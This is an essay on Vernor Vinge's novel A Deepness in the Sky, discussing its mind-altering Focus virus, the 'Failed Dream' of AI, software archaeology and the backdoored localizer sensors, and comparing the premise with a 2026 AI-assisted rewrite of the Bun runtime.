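# Focus, mindrot and the Failed Dream of artificial intelligence in Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky

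## The story and the ideas it rests on

*A Deepness in the Sky* is a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University until 2000. Tor Books published it in 1999. In 2000 it won the Hugo Award for Best Novel, the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award. It is a loose prequel to Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set some thirty thousand years earlier. The two books share one character, and a reader can follow either without the other.

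The novel is set thousands of years from now, in a human civilisation that has spread over many worlds and more or less stopped inventing things. Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, writes that people live for about five hundred years, travel in ships slower than light, and use computers that still run on a core of Unix, an operating system from around 1970. True artificial intelligence never arrived, and one society uses people as a substitute for it.

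### Two fleets at a dark star

The OnOff star shines for about 35 years and then goes dark for 215. Its only planet, Arachna, has intelligent natives, whom humans call Spiders because of their looks. In the dark years even the air freezes, and the Spiders hibernate underground in shelters they call deepnesses. They are only the third non-human intelligence that humans have found and are probably descended from starfarers, which makes them look valuable. They have just rediscovered radio, so they also look easy to handle.

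Two expeditions set out for this prize. The Qeng Ho (roughly "Chung Ho", after the Chinese admiral Zheng He) are interstellar traders who broadcast technical knowledge for free, on the theory that a civilisation that recovers from collapse makes a better customer. The Emergents recently recovered from such a collapse, with help from those broadcasts. The opening chapters, which the publisher's magazine reprinted as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), show the two sides assessing each other. The Qeng Ho have faster ships and more scientists. The Emergents have twice the tonnage, and Qeng Ho officers think their automation (Vinge's word for software and machines that do complex work without being minds) is strange and possibly better than their own.

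After a banquet in the Emergents' habitat, a linguist on the Qeng Ho side tells her boyfriend that their hosts talk like people accustomed to owning other people. He doesn't believe her. "Technical people don't make good slaves," he answers, because a high-tech society falls apart without their willing cooperation. His view is reasonable, but the Emergents have found a way around the need for willing cooperation.

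Focus is both the Emergents' technique for making a person care about nothing except one specialty and the state that results. It depends on mindrot, a virus that infects the brain. Mindrot began as a plague, and the Emergents learned to control it. They call Focused people "zipheads".

The strange automation turns out to include human beings. Brown (2017), in *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone*, describes the Focused as one more layer in the Emergents' automated systems. They remind him of a photograph from wartime Los Alamos of a roomful of women at adding machines, who together made up a kind of human computer. The comparison fits the division of labour, but unlike the Focused, the women could go home in the evening and think about something else.

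Seven characters matter for what follows:

- Tomas Nau commands the Emergent expedition. He is a Podmaster, a member of the Emergents' ruling class, and a charming and accomplished liar.
- Anne Reynolt is the Emergent director who manages the Focused.
- Trixia Bonsol is the linguist at the banquet, a recruit from the planet Triland. The Emergents Focus her as a translator of the Spiders' language.
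- Ezr Vinh is the boyfriend, a nineteen-year-old apprentice from a family that owns part of the Qeng Ho fleet.
- Qiwi Lisolet, fourteen at the outset, is the daughter of the Qeng Ho deputy captain and a brilliant engineer, whom Nau deceives and keeps close to him for years.
- Pham Nuwen is the half-legendary figure who made the Qeng Ho into an interstellar culture. He travels with the fleet as "Pham Trinli" and plays a boastful old fool.
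- Sherkaner Underhill is a Spider, an inventor of enormous range, who drags his country into the industrial age.

### Ambush, wait and revolt

The Qeng Ho committee in charge of the expedition cannot agree whether to cooperate with the Emergents, keep apart from them, go home or attack first. To break the deadlock, the fleet captain asks Ezr, who advises them to stay, but armed and wary. But the Emergents have used the banquet to infect their guests with a strain of mindrot that takes effect after a delay, and they attack when the symptoms set in.

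The Emergents narrowly win, but the fight damages both fleets so badly that nobody can leave. The OnOff system offers little to rebuild with beyond one frozen planet and a few enormous lumps of diamond. The Emergents need the skills of the defeated Qeng Ho to stay alive. Above all, they need an industrial economy that can repair starships, and the only people who might build one are asleep under the ice on Arachna.

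Everyone therefore waits for decades. The humans hide near the planet, listen to Spider radio once the star relights, and help Spider technology advance where they can. Nau has many of the captured specialists Focused and keeps the rest under surveillance. Most people spend most of the time in suspended animation so they can outlast the wait. The two human cultures start to mix. The Qeng Ho keep trading in captivity, and their black market becomes popular with ordinary Emergents.

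On the ground, the Spiders advance from roughly early-twentieth-century technology to nuclear power. Underhill wants his people to stay awake through the next dark period, with reactors to keep them warm, and in time to leave the planet, which would give them the "deepness in the sky" of the title. Religious opponents find this obscene, and rival nations build nuclear weapons.

Nau plans to exploit the rivalry by pushing the Spiders into a nuclear war and taking over what remains. Pham and Ezr have spent years on their own plot, and they strike as the crisis breaks. A small group of Spiders strikes at the same time, having long known about the humans overhead and secretly worked through the Focused translators. Together they bring down the Emergent rulers. The surviving humans become trading partners of the Spiders, and Pham announces that he will go to the Emergents' home worlds and free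 the Focused there too.

### What the characters do not know

The characters use the phrase "Failed Dreams" for technologies that humanity long expected and never got, among them true AI, faster-than-light travel and full nanotechnology. They speak of these with resignation, since their ancestors gave up hope long ago.

Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that the galaxy is divided into Zones with different physical rules, but the characters in *A Deepness in the Sky* don't. The rules become less restrictive with distance from the core. The novelist Jo Walton describes the Zones in Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008). No intelligence is possible at the centre. Around it lies the Slow Zone, where minds can reach the human level and nothing can travel faster than light. Next comes the Beyond, which allows faster-than-light travel and enhanced minds,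 and then the Transcend, which has godlike intelligences. Earth is in the Slow Zone, and all of *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place there.

The characters can't see any of this. To them, as Walton (2011) writes in *A Finite Future*, the Slow Zone is just the universe. A Qeng Ho engineer has a record of thousands of years of failed attempts at AI, but cannot tell whether it is impossible or merely very hard. Pham still suspects that there must be more somewhere, and at the end of the book he plans to look for it at the bright centre of the galaxy once he has dealt with the Emergents. For Walton this turns an otherwise happy ending into a tragedy, because the centre is exactly the wrong way to go.

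It follows that nobody should read the novel as an argument that AI cannot work. Its absence is a premise, and Vinge chose the premise for a writer's reason. He thought that superhuman intelligence was coming soon, and that it would make the future impossible to describe. In *A Finite Future* Walton treats the Zones as his way around that: they gave him somewhere to put spaceships with recognisable people in them. (She thinks the underlying belief is "completely kooky", and that it did his fiction a great deal of good.)

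Vinge also took the scenario seriously without any invented physics. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, a lecture to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) listed the novel under a future in which hardware and software stop improving. Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the early years of such a future the "Age of Failed Dreams" and blamed software for the failures.

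### The singularity, AI and IA

The technological singularity, a term Vinge did more than anyone to spread, does not happen in the novel. It is the point at which technology produces minds greater than human, after which people like us can no longer predict the future. In the 2007 talk, Vinge compared our chances of imagining what comes next with a flatworm's chances of imagining opera.

His best-known statement of the idea is older. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he named four ways it might arise. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

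The first of these is artificial intelligence in the plain sense, in which engineers build a separate mind. The last two are what Vinge called intelligence amplification, or IA, which raises the effective intelligence of existing people through tools or biology. The network falls somewhere between AI and IA. He thought IA would be easier to achieve, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human being. He counted any improvement in how people find information or pass it on as IA, and thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

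Vinge had also hoped that IA would be safer, but by the end of the essay he had mostly given up that hope. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) passed on a related worry from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that humans carry millions of years of bloody evolutionary baggage, so a machine built from scratch might be less inclined to destroy things than an amplified person. Vinge accepted the danger and proposed keeping the research public and spreading its benefits to as many people as possible.

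Two passages in the 1993 essay look like early sketches of the Emergents. In one, Vinge suggests research on computer networks that would make teams more effective than their members. Such a network might isolate each member's expertise from "ego issues", so that all of it went into the project. He added a caution in brackets that, in a political setting, this kind of automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. In the other passage, he imagines the humanlike minds that might do routine work inside a far greater intelligence, and gives some of them a "one-sidedness" and a dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. He was writing about benign office software in the first case and artificial minds in the second, six years before the novel came out, so any link to Focus is a reader's inference, though a fairly small one.

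Focus seems to fit the definition of IA, since it uses biology to get more out of human brains. But when Vinge listed his own stories about IA through bioscience in the Accelerating Change talk, he named two others but not this novel, which he put among futures in which the singularity never comes. It also seems odd to call a person amplified who has lost interest in everything but one task.

The plot alone does not settle what narrow tool intelligence can do. Each of the Focused works superbly within a single specialty. People hope for much the same from a tool AI, a system that answers or computes on request and has no aims of its own. It is unclear whether enough such specialists would add up to the AI that nobody in the novel managed to build, or whether they would still need someone outside to tell them what is worth doing.

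Another question is whose intelligence Focus amplifies. Trixia becomes a better translator than she could ever have been as a free woman, but Nau gets the translations.

The last question is who rules whom. Nau does not speak the Spiders' language, and he depends on the Focused, whose minds he has had altered, for nearly everything he knows about the planet he intends to conquer. For most of the book, though, the answer seems obvious, because the Podmasters own the Focused.

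## The Qeng Ho's software and the Failed Dream of artificial intelligence

The Emergents build people into their automated systems because, in this future, software can do a great deal but cannot exercise judgement. The Qeng Ho face the same limit. In *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky*, their fleet has just crossed fifty light-years, yet two teenagers, Ezr and Qiwi, spend a work shift cleaning bacterial filters under the hydroponic ponds and taking samples by hand. Machines could do most of the job, but a few of the decisions are beyond the best automation, and nobody has bothered to build remote controls for them.

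The Qeng Ho have no thinking machines, which the characters count among the Failed Dreams. They rely instead on an enormous stock of old programs and a profession devoted to searching it. The computer scientist John Regehr, in *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky*, includes antigravity and lasting civilisations on the list of Failed Dreams. Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future*, notes that nobody can upload a mind to a computer or get a machine to translate a language.

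### Code from before spaceflight

A flashback shows Pham Nuwen as a young man learning to program aboard a Qeng Ho ship, the *Reprise*. He comes from Canberra, a colony world that had reverted to a medieval society. The blog post *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (akkartik, 2014) reproduces the scene. Pham compares the ship's software to the rubbish heap behind his father's castle, where a stream had cut ten metres down to the wrecks of the first colonists' machines. Unlike those wrecks, the ship's programs still run, including some written five thousand years ago, before anyone left Earth. Pham thinks this is wonderful, but Sura, who is teaching him, thinks it is horrible.

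Vinge's example is the Qeng Ho clock, which counts in seconds because days and years mean little to people who move between stars. A small program keeps the count beneath complicated corrections for relativity. The Qeng Ho take the count to start when a human first stood on the Moon, but the program's code shows that it starts about fifteen million seconds later, at time zero of one of the first computer operating systems.

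The operating system is Unix, which counts time from midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 1970. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon at 02:56 UTC on 21 July 1969, which was 163 days, 21 hours and 4 minutes earlier, or 14,159,040 seconds. Vinge's figure of fifteen million seconds is therefore about ten days too long. The error doesn't affect the joke, which is that a whole culture thinks it dates its history from the Moon landing but actually uses a round number that some programmers found convenient.

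Unlike the clock, much of the old code is dangerous. Programmers wrote many of the lower layers for situations quite unlike the present ones, and every so often conflicts between layers cause fatal accidents. The most common accidents in spaceflight come from old programs used for the wrong purpose.

### "We should rewrite it all"

Pham wants to throw all the software away and start again, as most programmers do in their first month at a new job. Sura, who has just spent four days hunting a fault in the suspended-animation system, tells him that people have done it. Their crewmate Bret Trinli, whose surname Pham later uses as an alias, corrects her, saying that people have only tried.

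Bret says that even the top levels of the fleet's software would take Pham and a thousand friends about a century to reproduce. The friends would also make mistakes of their own, so the fleet would end up with a new set of inconsistencies in place of the old one. And the new system would still not fit all the applications that someone occasionally needs. The last point seems to me the hardest to get round, because more programmers would not help when nobody has a list of what the old code is for.

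Sura calls the situation a "mature programming environment". Hardware reached its final limit long ago, and programmers then had centuries to write for it, so there is now more important code than anybody can put in order. She thinks the best a person can do is understand broadly how the layers fit together and know how to search for the odd tool that might help.

Sura's own problem that week shows how this works. The ship is short of the fluid that cools the "coffins" in which the crew sleep between stars, and backward Canberra had none for sale. The obvious remedy is to move the coffins next to the rear hull and let the heat radiate into space, but the ship has no equipment designed for that. Sura searches the old software and finds a program that another crew hacked together to manage the temperatures five hundred years earlier, when they ran short in a similar way after a war at a place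 called Torma. The program is "almost precisely" what she needs, but the remaining differences have to be fixed because a small mismatch could kill the sleepers.

Programmer-archaeologists find old software, work out what it does, and adapt it. In *Programmer Archaeologist*, Humberto Ortiz Zuazaga quotes another part of Pham's education, in which his teacher warns that "many of those programs are lies, all of them are buggy". Pham wants to join the profession because it is the most profitable one in human space. This makes sense when there is more code than the people who understand it can keep up with. New programs are cheap to write, but knowing which of the thousands of existing ones are safe for a crew to use is worth a lot of money.

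Real programmers recognised themselves in this. Walton laughed at the job title, being married to a programmer whose answer to most problems is that he could write a script but will first look for one that somebody else has written. Salon's *Prowling the ruins of ancient software* (2003) described software archaeology as an existing activity and Grady Booch, then chief scientist at an IBM software subsidiary, as one of its frustrated practitioners. Booch worried that people would lose the ability to read old files, a loss the Qeng Ho have somehow escaped. He imagined a professor a thousand years from now using a disk full of great art as a coaster because nobody can decode JPEG images any more.

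Stephen Diehl, in *Does the Star Trek Computer Run on COBOL?*, lists present-day equivalents of the Qeng Ho's old software. Banks still process trillions of dollars a day with programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and much scientific software calls routines in Fortran, which is about as old. Diehl partly defends this practice, because the old routines work, checking a replacement against decades of results would be a huge job, and programmers can add new features sooner if they don't have to rewrite what lies underneath. He also mentions an alternative that nobody offers Pham. In Japan, builders demolish certain Shinto shrines every twenty years and rebuild them by the old methods, partly so that each generation learns how. A society that did the same with its software would never need software archaeologists, but it would have to treat rebuilding as a permanent expense and start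 before it had too much old code, and the Qeng Ho have already accumulated several thousand years of it.

### The localizers

So far the old code has been dangerous by accident. The plot turns on some that is dangerous on purpose.

The Qeng Ho own localizers, networked sensors about a millimetre long, each with its own processor. Regehr, who has worked on real sensor networks, collects the details Vinge gives of their design. Weak microwave pulses, about ten a second, power the localizers, which go dead within minutes without them. Each has about as much computing power as a personal computer of our time, can see in every direction, and works out its position by timing radio signals to its neighbours. The Emergents adopt the devices for surveillance and spread millions of them through a space four hundred metres across. The network takes just under three hours to stabilise and begin sending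 good data.

Besides watching, the devices can put signals into nearby computer networks and into the human nervous system, so a pair of them can act as a display that only one person sees. They can even slowly pile up grit around a switch until it sticks. Eugen Leitl (2002) pointed out on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts that working out positions, the job that gives localizers their name, was only a small part of what they could do. Pham had an advantage because he could exchange information with the cloud without wearing visible equipment, and could use the cloud as one large computer.

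Years of software archaeology go into deciding whether the localizers are safe. A localizer supplies its own technical manual on request, but there are at least three versions, and some leave out part of what the device can do. The code is so large and tangled that the investigation fails to find the trapdoors, which are hidden ways in for those who know the secret. Brown also describes Pham as knowing about powers buried deep in the Qeng Ho's software. Pham lets the Emergents come to depend on the localizers and then uses that knowledge against them.

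It is worth being clear about why the audit fails. An inspector can test whether a program does everything in its manual. To show that it does nothing else, the inspector has to understand all of it, and Sura has already explained that nobody understands all of anything. The complexity that kills crews by accident therefore also hides whatever somebody chose to put there. Regehr gives the designers' reasoning: a day might come when the Qeng Ho needed to trick someone into installing a network of these devices, and could then take over through it. (These are the sympathetic traders who give away technical knowledge for free.)

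Security specialists liked this part. Matt Crawford (2001), in *Tamperproof devices and backdoors*, recommended the novel to a cryptography mailing list as a story whose plot depends on software verification without being tedious. Alex Groce, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compared it with real software in a review for software engineers. He cited Heartbleed and "goto fail", two notorious bugs found in 2014 in software meant to keep internet traffic private. If a few years of ordinary development can leave holes like those, he found it easy to imagine a vast number of them after several centuries. Both bugs were mistakes, though, and the localizers are a harder case because whoever planted their trapdoors also had a hand in the documentation.

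### Too complex, or physically impossible?

Nobody in the novel can build a mind. The only explanation available to the characters is that software is too hard, but a reader who knows both books has a second one to consider.

Groce thinks Vinge got this from Fred Brooks's famous essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986), or at least that the plot and even the theme depend on the essay being right "with a vengeance". Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into two sorts. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as a clumsy programming language or a machine that takes all night to return a result. Essential difficulties come from the nature of software itself. A large program has a huge number of parts that affect one another. It has to conform to other systems and to human institutions, which nobody designed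 to be tidy. People keep demanding changes to it, and no single diagram can show all of it.

Better tools reduce only the accidental part. If a fraction *a* of all effort goes into accidental difficulties, a perfect tool that removed them all would multiply output by 1/(1 − *a*). Output would double if *a* were one half, but a tenfold gain would require nine tenths. Brooks thought that earlier advances such as high-level languages had already dealt with too much of the accidental part for *a* to be that high. He therefore predicted that no single development in technology or management would by itself bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He considered artificial intelligence and didn't expect it to be an exception.

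Bret's speech to Pham fits this well. The new inconsistencies and the forgotten applications are essential difficulties, which a better compiler would not remove. Groce adds that Vinge seems to regard AI as the only serious silver bullet, but people cannot build it because software is too hard to write without AI's help. Groce reads this as a sorrow that runs through the book and a threat to what humans might become, and says it tempts the programmer-archaeologist to consider a monstrous way out, by which he means Focus.

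He also mentions computer scientists who complained online that the setting is unrealistic because some present-day technique is already the silver bullet. The complaint is weak because the Qeng Ho picked over the golden ages of a hundred civilisations, and it would be odd if none of those civilisations had tried the technique.

Vinge gives the other explanation in *A Fire Upon the Deep*: AI is physically impossible in the Slow Zone, where *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place. If so, Pham and his thousand friends could spend their century replacing the tangle of old code with a flawless system and still have no AI.

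The characters reason by induction that because many civilisations have tried to create artificial intelligence over thousands of years and all have failed, the next will fail too. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. After a thousand failures, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about one in a thousand. That estimate would be excellent advice for a Qeng Ho investor, though it is slightly too high because the true chance is zero.

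But the rule works only if all the attempts, including the next one, are alike. Every attempt on record took place in the Slow Zone, so the record contains no information about anywhere else. Nor does it show why the attempts failed. Machine minds may be impossible everywhere, they may merely be too complicated for humans, or the local physics may forbid them. Any of the three would have produced the same thousands of years of failure, so the characters are justified in expecting failure, but the record gives them no reason to prefer their explanation of it.

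Another weakness, which they could have noticed without knowing about the Zones, is that their attempts are not independent of each other. The Emergents, for example, recovered with the help of Qeng Ho broadcasts, and Qiwi says they would still be squatting in ruins without the broadcasts. A civilisation that recovers using the shared library presumably inherits the same code and the same opinions about what isn't worth trying, so a thousand such failures might provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

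The Spiders' planet contains "cavorite", a substance with antigravity properties, so one of the Failed Dreams turns out to be possible. Walton takes cavorite to come from the Beyond, but nobody in the story can know that. They can see that something on the list of impossible things exists, which should make them somewhat less confident that the rest are impossible. Pham's hope of finding more elsewhere therefore looks sensible, although he picks the wrong direction to search. Walton observes that the Spiders accept antigravity happily. They have no history of disappointment to make them doubt it.

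### Vinge's own account

In a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) called the kind of future in *A Deepness in the Sky* "Legacy Software Forever". In this scenario, progress levels off into an equilibrium because either hardware engineers run out of ideas or programmers find that they cannot manage complexity above a certain level. He set the novel thousands of years after that point.

One of the signs he told his audience to watch for was "Murphy's counterpoint", a parody of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under Murphy's counterpoint, the best that software can achieve grows only with the *logarithm* of the hardware's power. Twenty doublings make a computer about a million times more powerful but give software only twenty equal steps of improvement. Each step needs twice as much hardware as the one before, and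 sooner or later buyers will stop paying for it.

Two years later, in the notes for *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge worked the idea out as a chain of events and named the result the Age of Failed Dreams. The chain begins with nobody ever working out how to "do the software", and programming remains engineering work. Projects that try to use the growing power of computers fail more and more spectacularly, until some fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it and their sponsors abandon them. Failed attempts at total automation are especially frightening. Vinge wrote that human air traffic controllers occasionally let two planes collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system might send a dozen to the same point in the sky.

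The damage then spreads to hardware. Customers who cannot use faster chips stop asking for them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails with no physical barrier in sight. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it needed the next generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest. People end up with superb audio-visual entertainment and gigantic databases that no software can properly exploit. By then hardly anyone is surprised to have neither strong AI nor nanotechnological assemblers, which would have needed something like AI to work at their best.

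The beginning of the chain had real precedents. At the talk, Vinge could point to enormous projects that had already failed at the FBI, at the American tax authority and in air traffic control. He also returned to young Pham's proposal. Once progress stopped, he wrote, there might finally be time to go back over a century of "really crummy software" and redo it cleanly, though he added "(Yeah, right.)"

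Vinge did not expect the Age of Failed Dreams to happen. He opened his 2007 talk by saying that the singularity was still the most likely future short of catastrophe, and he described the Age of Failed Dreams in order to take the alternative seriously. In 2005 he had also listed signs that would point towards the singularity. Biological models of problem-solving, such as neural networks, would finally get good enough hardware. Programming would become more like training or teaching, or even sociology. The resulting software would waste computing power on a scale that would shock the most careless programmer of 2005, and people would have to decide whether to trust it with lives.

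### The premise in 2026

A reader in 2026 can check which of Vinge's two lists the world resembles, and the best single test is a software rewrite.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that caused them. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner shared the traditional view that rewrites are a terrible idea. He estimated that this one would take a small team a year, during which Bun would get no other improvements.

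Sumner did it in eleven days, mostly with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this also serves as advertising. He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to turn each pattern in Zig into Rust, and the model wrote a guide from the results. He tested it on three files, then started on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, copies of the model were damaging one another's work because they were all running commands on the same store of files. Sumner forbade those commands and divided 64 copies into four groups. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change and were instructed to assume it was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled without errors. The first complete version then produced around 16,000 compiler errors, which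 the copies also worked through. In July 2026 Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version already running inside another Anthropic product on what he took to be millions of devices, although it had not yet appeared in an ordinary numbered release.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and quotes Sumner's later estimate that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Pham's rewrite would take a thousand people a century, or 100,000 years of work, which is about 33,000 times as much as the Bun rewrite. At the same rate, it would now cost roughly $5.5 billion, which the Qeng Ho, who own interstellar fleets, could surely afford. With a thousand Bun-sized projects running at once, it would take about a year.

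The calculation assumes that 33,000 separate rewrites would fit together, and Bret argued that they wouldn't. Sumner's project addresses Bret's point about size, but his other points mostly don't apply to it because it was a mechanical port. The new program had to have the same structure as the old one and do the same things. Bun also had a test suite of about a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust, which gave a clear standard for whether the new program did the same things. In Brooks's terms, people had already dealt with the essential difficulty, and the model removed an accidental one. The Pragmatic Engineer lists much the same conditions: a superb set of tests, an engineer who knows the code very well and badly wants the job done, and a willingness to spend heavily without being sure of the result. The Qeng Ho don't seem to have the tests. A faithful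 port of the localizers' software would also copy its trapdoors.

Much of the chain of events Vinge described has clearly not happened. Customers still want faster chips, and AI companies buy all they can get. The gigantic databases did not go unused for lack of software, because developers trained language models on such collections of text. Machine translation between the major human languages is now routine, though the Qeng Ho, with eight thousand more years of work behind them, don't have it. Working out an alien language with no dictionary is harder, so Trixia's work might still have been needed. People in 2026 are arguing about whether current systems count as general intelligence, rather than resigning themselves to failure as Vinge described. On this evidence, Earth does not appear to be in the Slow Zone.

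A few of Vinge's symptoms have some support. General nanotechnological assemblers have not arrived. Large software projects still fail, but they also failed in 2007, so this symptom isn't much use for diagnosis. Software is also still partly the province of engineers. Sumner supervised closely during his eleven days and read a lot of output. But his work was closer to Vinge's other list. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions rather than the code, and his worst early trouble was getting 64 workers to share a workspace, which is arguably a sociological problem.

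I would therefore separate two ideas that the novel combines, the Failed Dream of AI and the mature programming environment. Vinge never offered the Failed Dream as a forecast, but it looks like a poor one, and the route that engineers took suggests why. They trained large models on top of the world's tangled software, with its ancient layers still running underneath, instead of untangling it first and building a mind on clean foundations. The mature programming environment has held up much better. Sura complained that there was already more code than anyone could put in order, and the new tools produce it at a rate she never had to deal with. At its peak, Sumner's project wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. But that project was a port with a million ready-made tests, so it could not show whether the same tools can read and explain old code well enough to keep the accumulated software under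 control.

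## Trixia Bonsol: how mindrot makes a Focused specialist

The Qeng Ho cope with the limits of software by searching their old programs for one that nearly fits the task, while the Emergents take a person who already has the skill they need and make her unable to care about anything else. Vinge shows the result most fully in Trixia Bonsol.

In the novel's opening chapter, which BingeBooks' *A Deepness in the Sky* reprints, Trixia is a twenty-five-year-old postdoctoral linguist. She comes from Triland, where she could take a doctorate only because a deal with the Qeng Ho had shaken up the school system. She keeps images of her parents and sisters on the walls of her quarters. She loves to talk about the history of Earth before spaceflight, which is Ezr's special subject and a hobby for her. Ezr has promised to propose to her no more than once per megasecond (about eleven and a half days), and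 so far she hasn't said yes.

At the Emergents' banquet, Trixia jokes that their hosts may not be trying to poison them after all. Nau ends his toast by hoping for "a greater focus in the future". On the way out, Trixia stops at every painting. They are landscapes with strange light and geometry, exact down to single threads of grass. She later tells Ezr that normal, happy people did not make them, and he answers that great artists are often unhappy. Focused artists probably painted them. By the time Trixia realizes something is wrong, the Emergents have already infected their guests.

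### How the infection works

The Emergents used mindrot, an old plague from their home world, as a weapon at the banquet, where it only had to make the Qeng Ho ill at the right moment. But Focus requires an infection that stays in the brain for years without killing its host.

The Emergents cannot give everyone such an infection. In *Vinge's Focus Virus (was "A Deepness in the Sky")*, a Usenet forum thread started by Muir (1999), Elisabeth Carey pointed out that many of the Qeng Ho fall ill but then clear the virus completely. The Emergents had met such resistance before, but never in so large a share of a population. Trixia, a Trilander, has no Qeng Ho ancestry to protect her.

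In people who stay infected, the Emergents use a variant of the virus that can release neurotoxins. Some of the virus's molecules are paramagnetic, so a magnetic field weakly attracts them, and others are diamagnetic, so a field weakly repels them. A technician puts the patient in a device like a hospital MRI scanner that can also act on the brain. By changing the magnetic field at a chosen spot, the technician makes the virus release its toxin only there. The technician continues until the patient is interested only in a single specialty.

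The mindrot toxin presumably makes someone a better translator by suppressing whatever competes with translation for their attention, since the skill was already there. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Deepness in the Sky* instead says that the virus increases the number of connections in the brain, and that the victim gains competence in one field at the expense of social skills. These accounts could both be true if the toxins direct the person's attention and years of single-minded work then build up the connections. But if Focus only suppressed other interests, they would come back once a technician stopped the toxin. New connections would be much harder to undo without damage, which is closer to what happens to Trixia.

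Tuning, the adjustment of the infection with the scanner, continues after the specialty is in place. Tony Zbaraschuk, another participant in the 1999 discussion, concluded that Focus could not survive the next collapse of a civilisation that relied on it, because it needs advanced scanners.

### What biology allows

Some real viruses infect the brain and change behaviour. Rabies can make an animal aggressive, and herpes simplex occasionally causes an encephalitis that destroys memory while leaving other abilities largely intact. Drugs can also produce something like an obsession. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, or spend hours sorting and dismantling objects for no purpose. Biologists routinely use harmless viruses to carry new genes into nerve cells, so a modified virus that makes brain cells produce a behaviour-changing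 substance is a fairly modest invention.

The magnetic trigger is harder. At body temperature, the random jostling of molecules has a typical energy of about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In a strong hospital scanner, at 3 tesla, the magnetic energy of a single unpaired electron is about 2.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, roughly 150 times smaller. A scanner therefore can't simply pull one paramagnetic molecule into a new shape. Diamagnetic effects are weaker still. Some bacteria steer by the Earth's magnetic field, but they grow chains of magnetic crystals to do so.

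Researchers have nevertheless tried to control proteins with magnets, an approach called "magnetogenetics", but most of the early claims failed to replicate. On the podcast The New Biology, Maria Ingaramo and Andrew York describe MagLOV, a protein they engineered to respond strongly to magnetic fields. They hope for cancer drugs that circulate throughout the body but become active only at the tumour, and Vinge's technicians use the same principle on the brain. Ingaramo co-founded the company developing the technology and York advises it, so their hopes deserve some scepticism, but a magnetic switch for a biological molecule no longer looks like pure fantasy.

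The brain map that Focus requires has no real counterpart. To make a linguist care only about linguistics, a technician would have to know which of her nerve cells to silence. Real scanners usually distinguish regions about a millimetre across, each of which may contain tens of thousands of these cells, and nobody knows how to find a person's love of languages or her affection for her sisters among them.

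### Why the education comes first

The Emergents normally Focus people after they have finished higher education and become experts in something. Muir observed in his 1999 post that the best results come from people who were already good at the work and deeply engaged in it. Trixia had her doctorate, and Ali Lin, Qiwi's father and the other Focused person readers see at close range, was a gifted designer of gardens and parks.

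Trixia's skill as a Focused linguist depends on what she learned before she was Focused, because mindrot itself contains no knowledge of linguistics. Focused people can still learn, and Trixia masters the Spiders' language after her capture. But she does so with methods she acquired as a free woman, in a life that included teachers, arguments with colleagues, and an interest in paintings. A child Focused at five would have none of these, and probably no specialty for a technician to find. One participant, EdLincoln, pointed out that someone has to bring a person up normally and send him to school for years before Focus is any use. He also noted that if students who do well at university might be Focused, they have an incentive not to do too well.

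Early life may also affect how much of themselves people keep under Focus. David Jones noticed that the most creative of the Focused did not come from Emergent society, and Lydia Nickerson wondered whether growing up to be independent had left something in their minds that Focus did not remove. This idea rests on only three characters, and Vinge shows hardly any Emergent-born Focused up close for comparison.

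### Trixia at work

After her capture Trixia works in a small cell, typing, with her eyes on images that only she can see. In a scene that a reader quotes in the comments on *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Ezr visits and tells her that she is a human being and not a machine. She goes on typing. (She does react ten or fifteen seconds later, for reasons that have to do with the Spiders.)

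Focus has given Trixia attention that never wanders. She doesn't get bored, think about lunch, worry about a friend, or stop at the end of the day, as an ordinary translator would. Nobody has to motivate her, because the work is now the only thing she wants.

The same process has removed nearly everything else. Muir writes that the Focused can barely feed themselves and that most would soon die without care. Somebody has to tell them to eat, wash and sleep, so, as Carey argues, even a kind keeper would need to build in some obedience. Standards of care are low. EdLincoln recalls a technician who was proud that only a quarter of the Focused in his charge had injured their hands.

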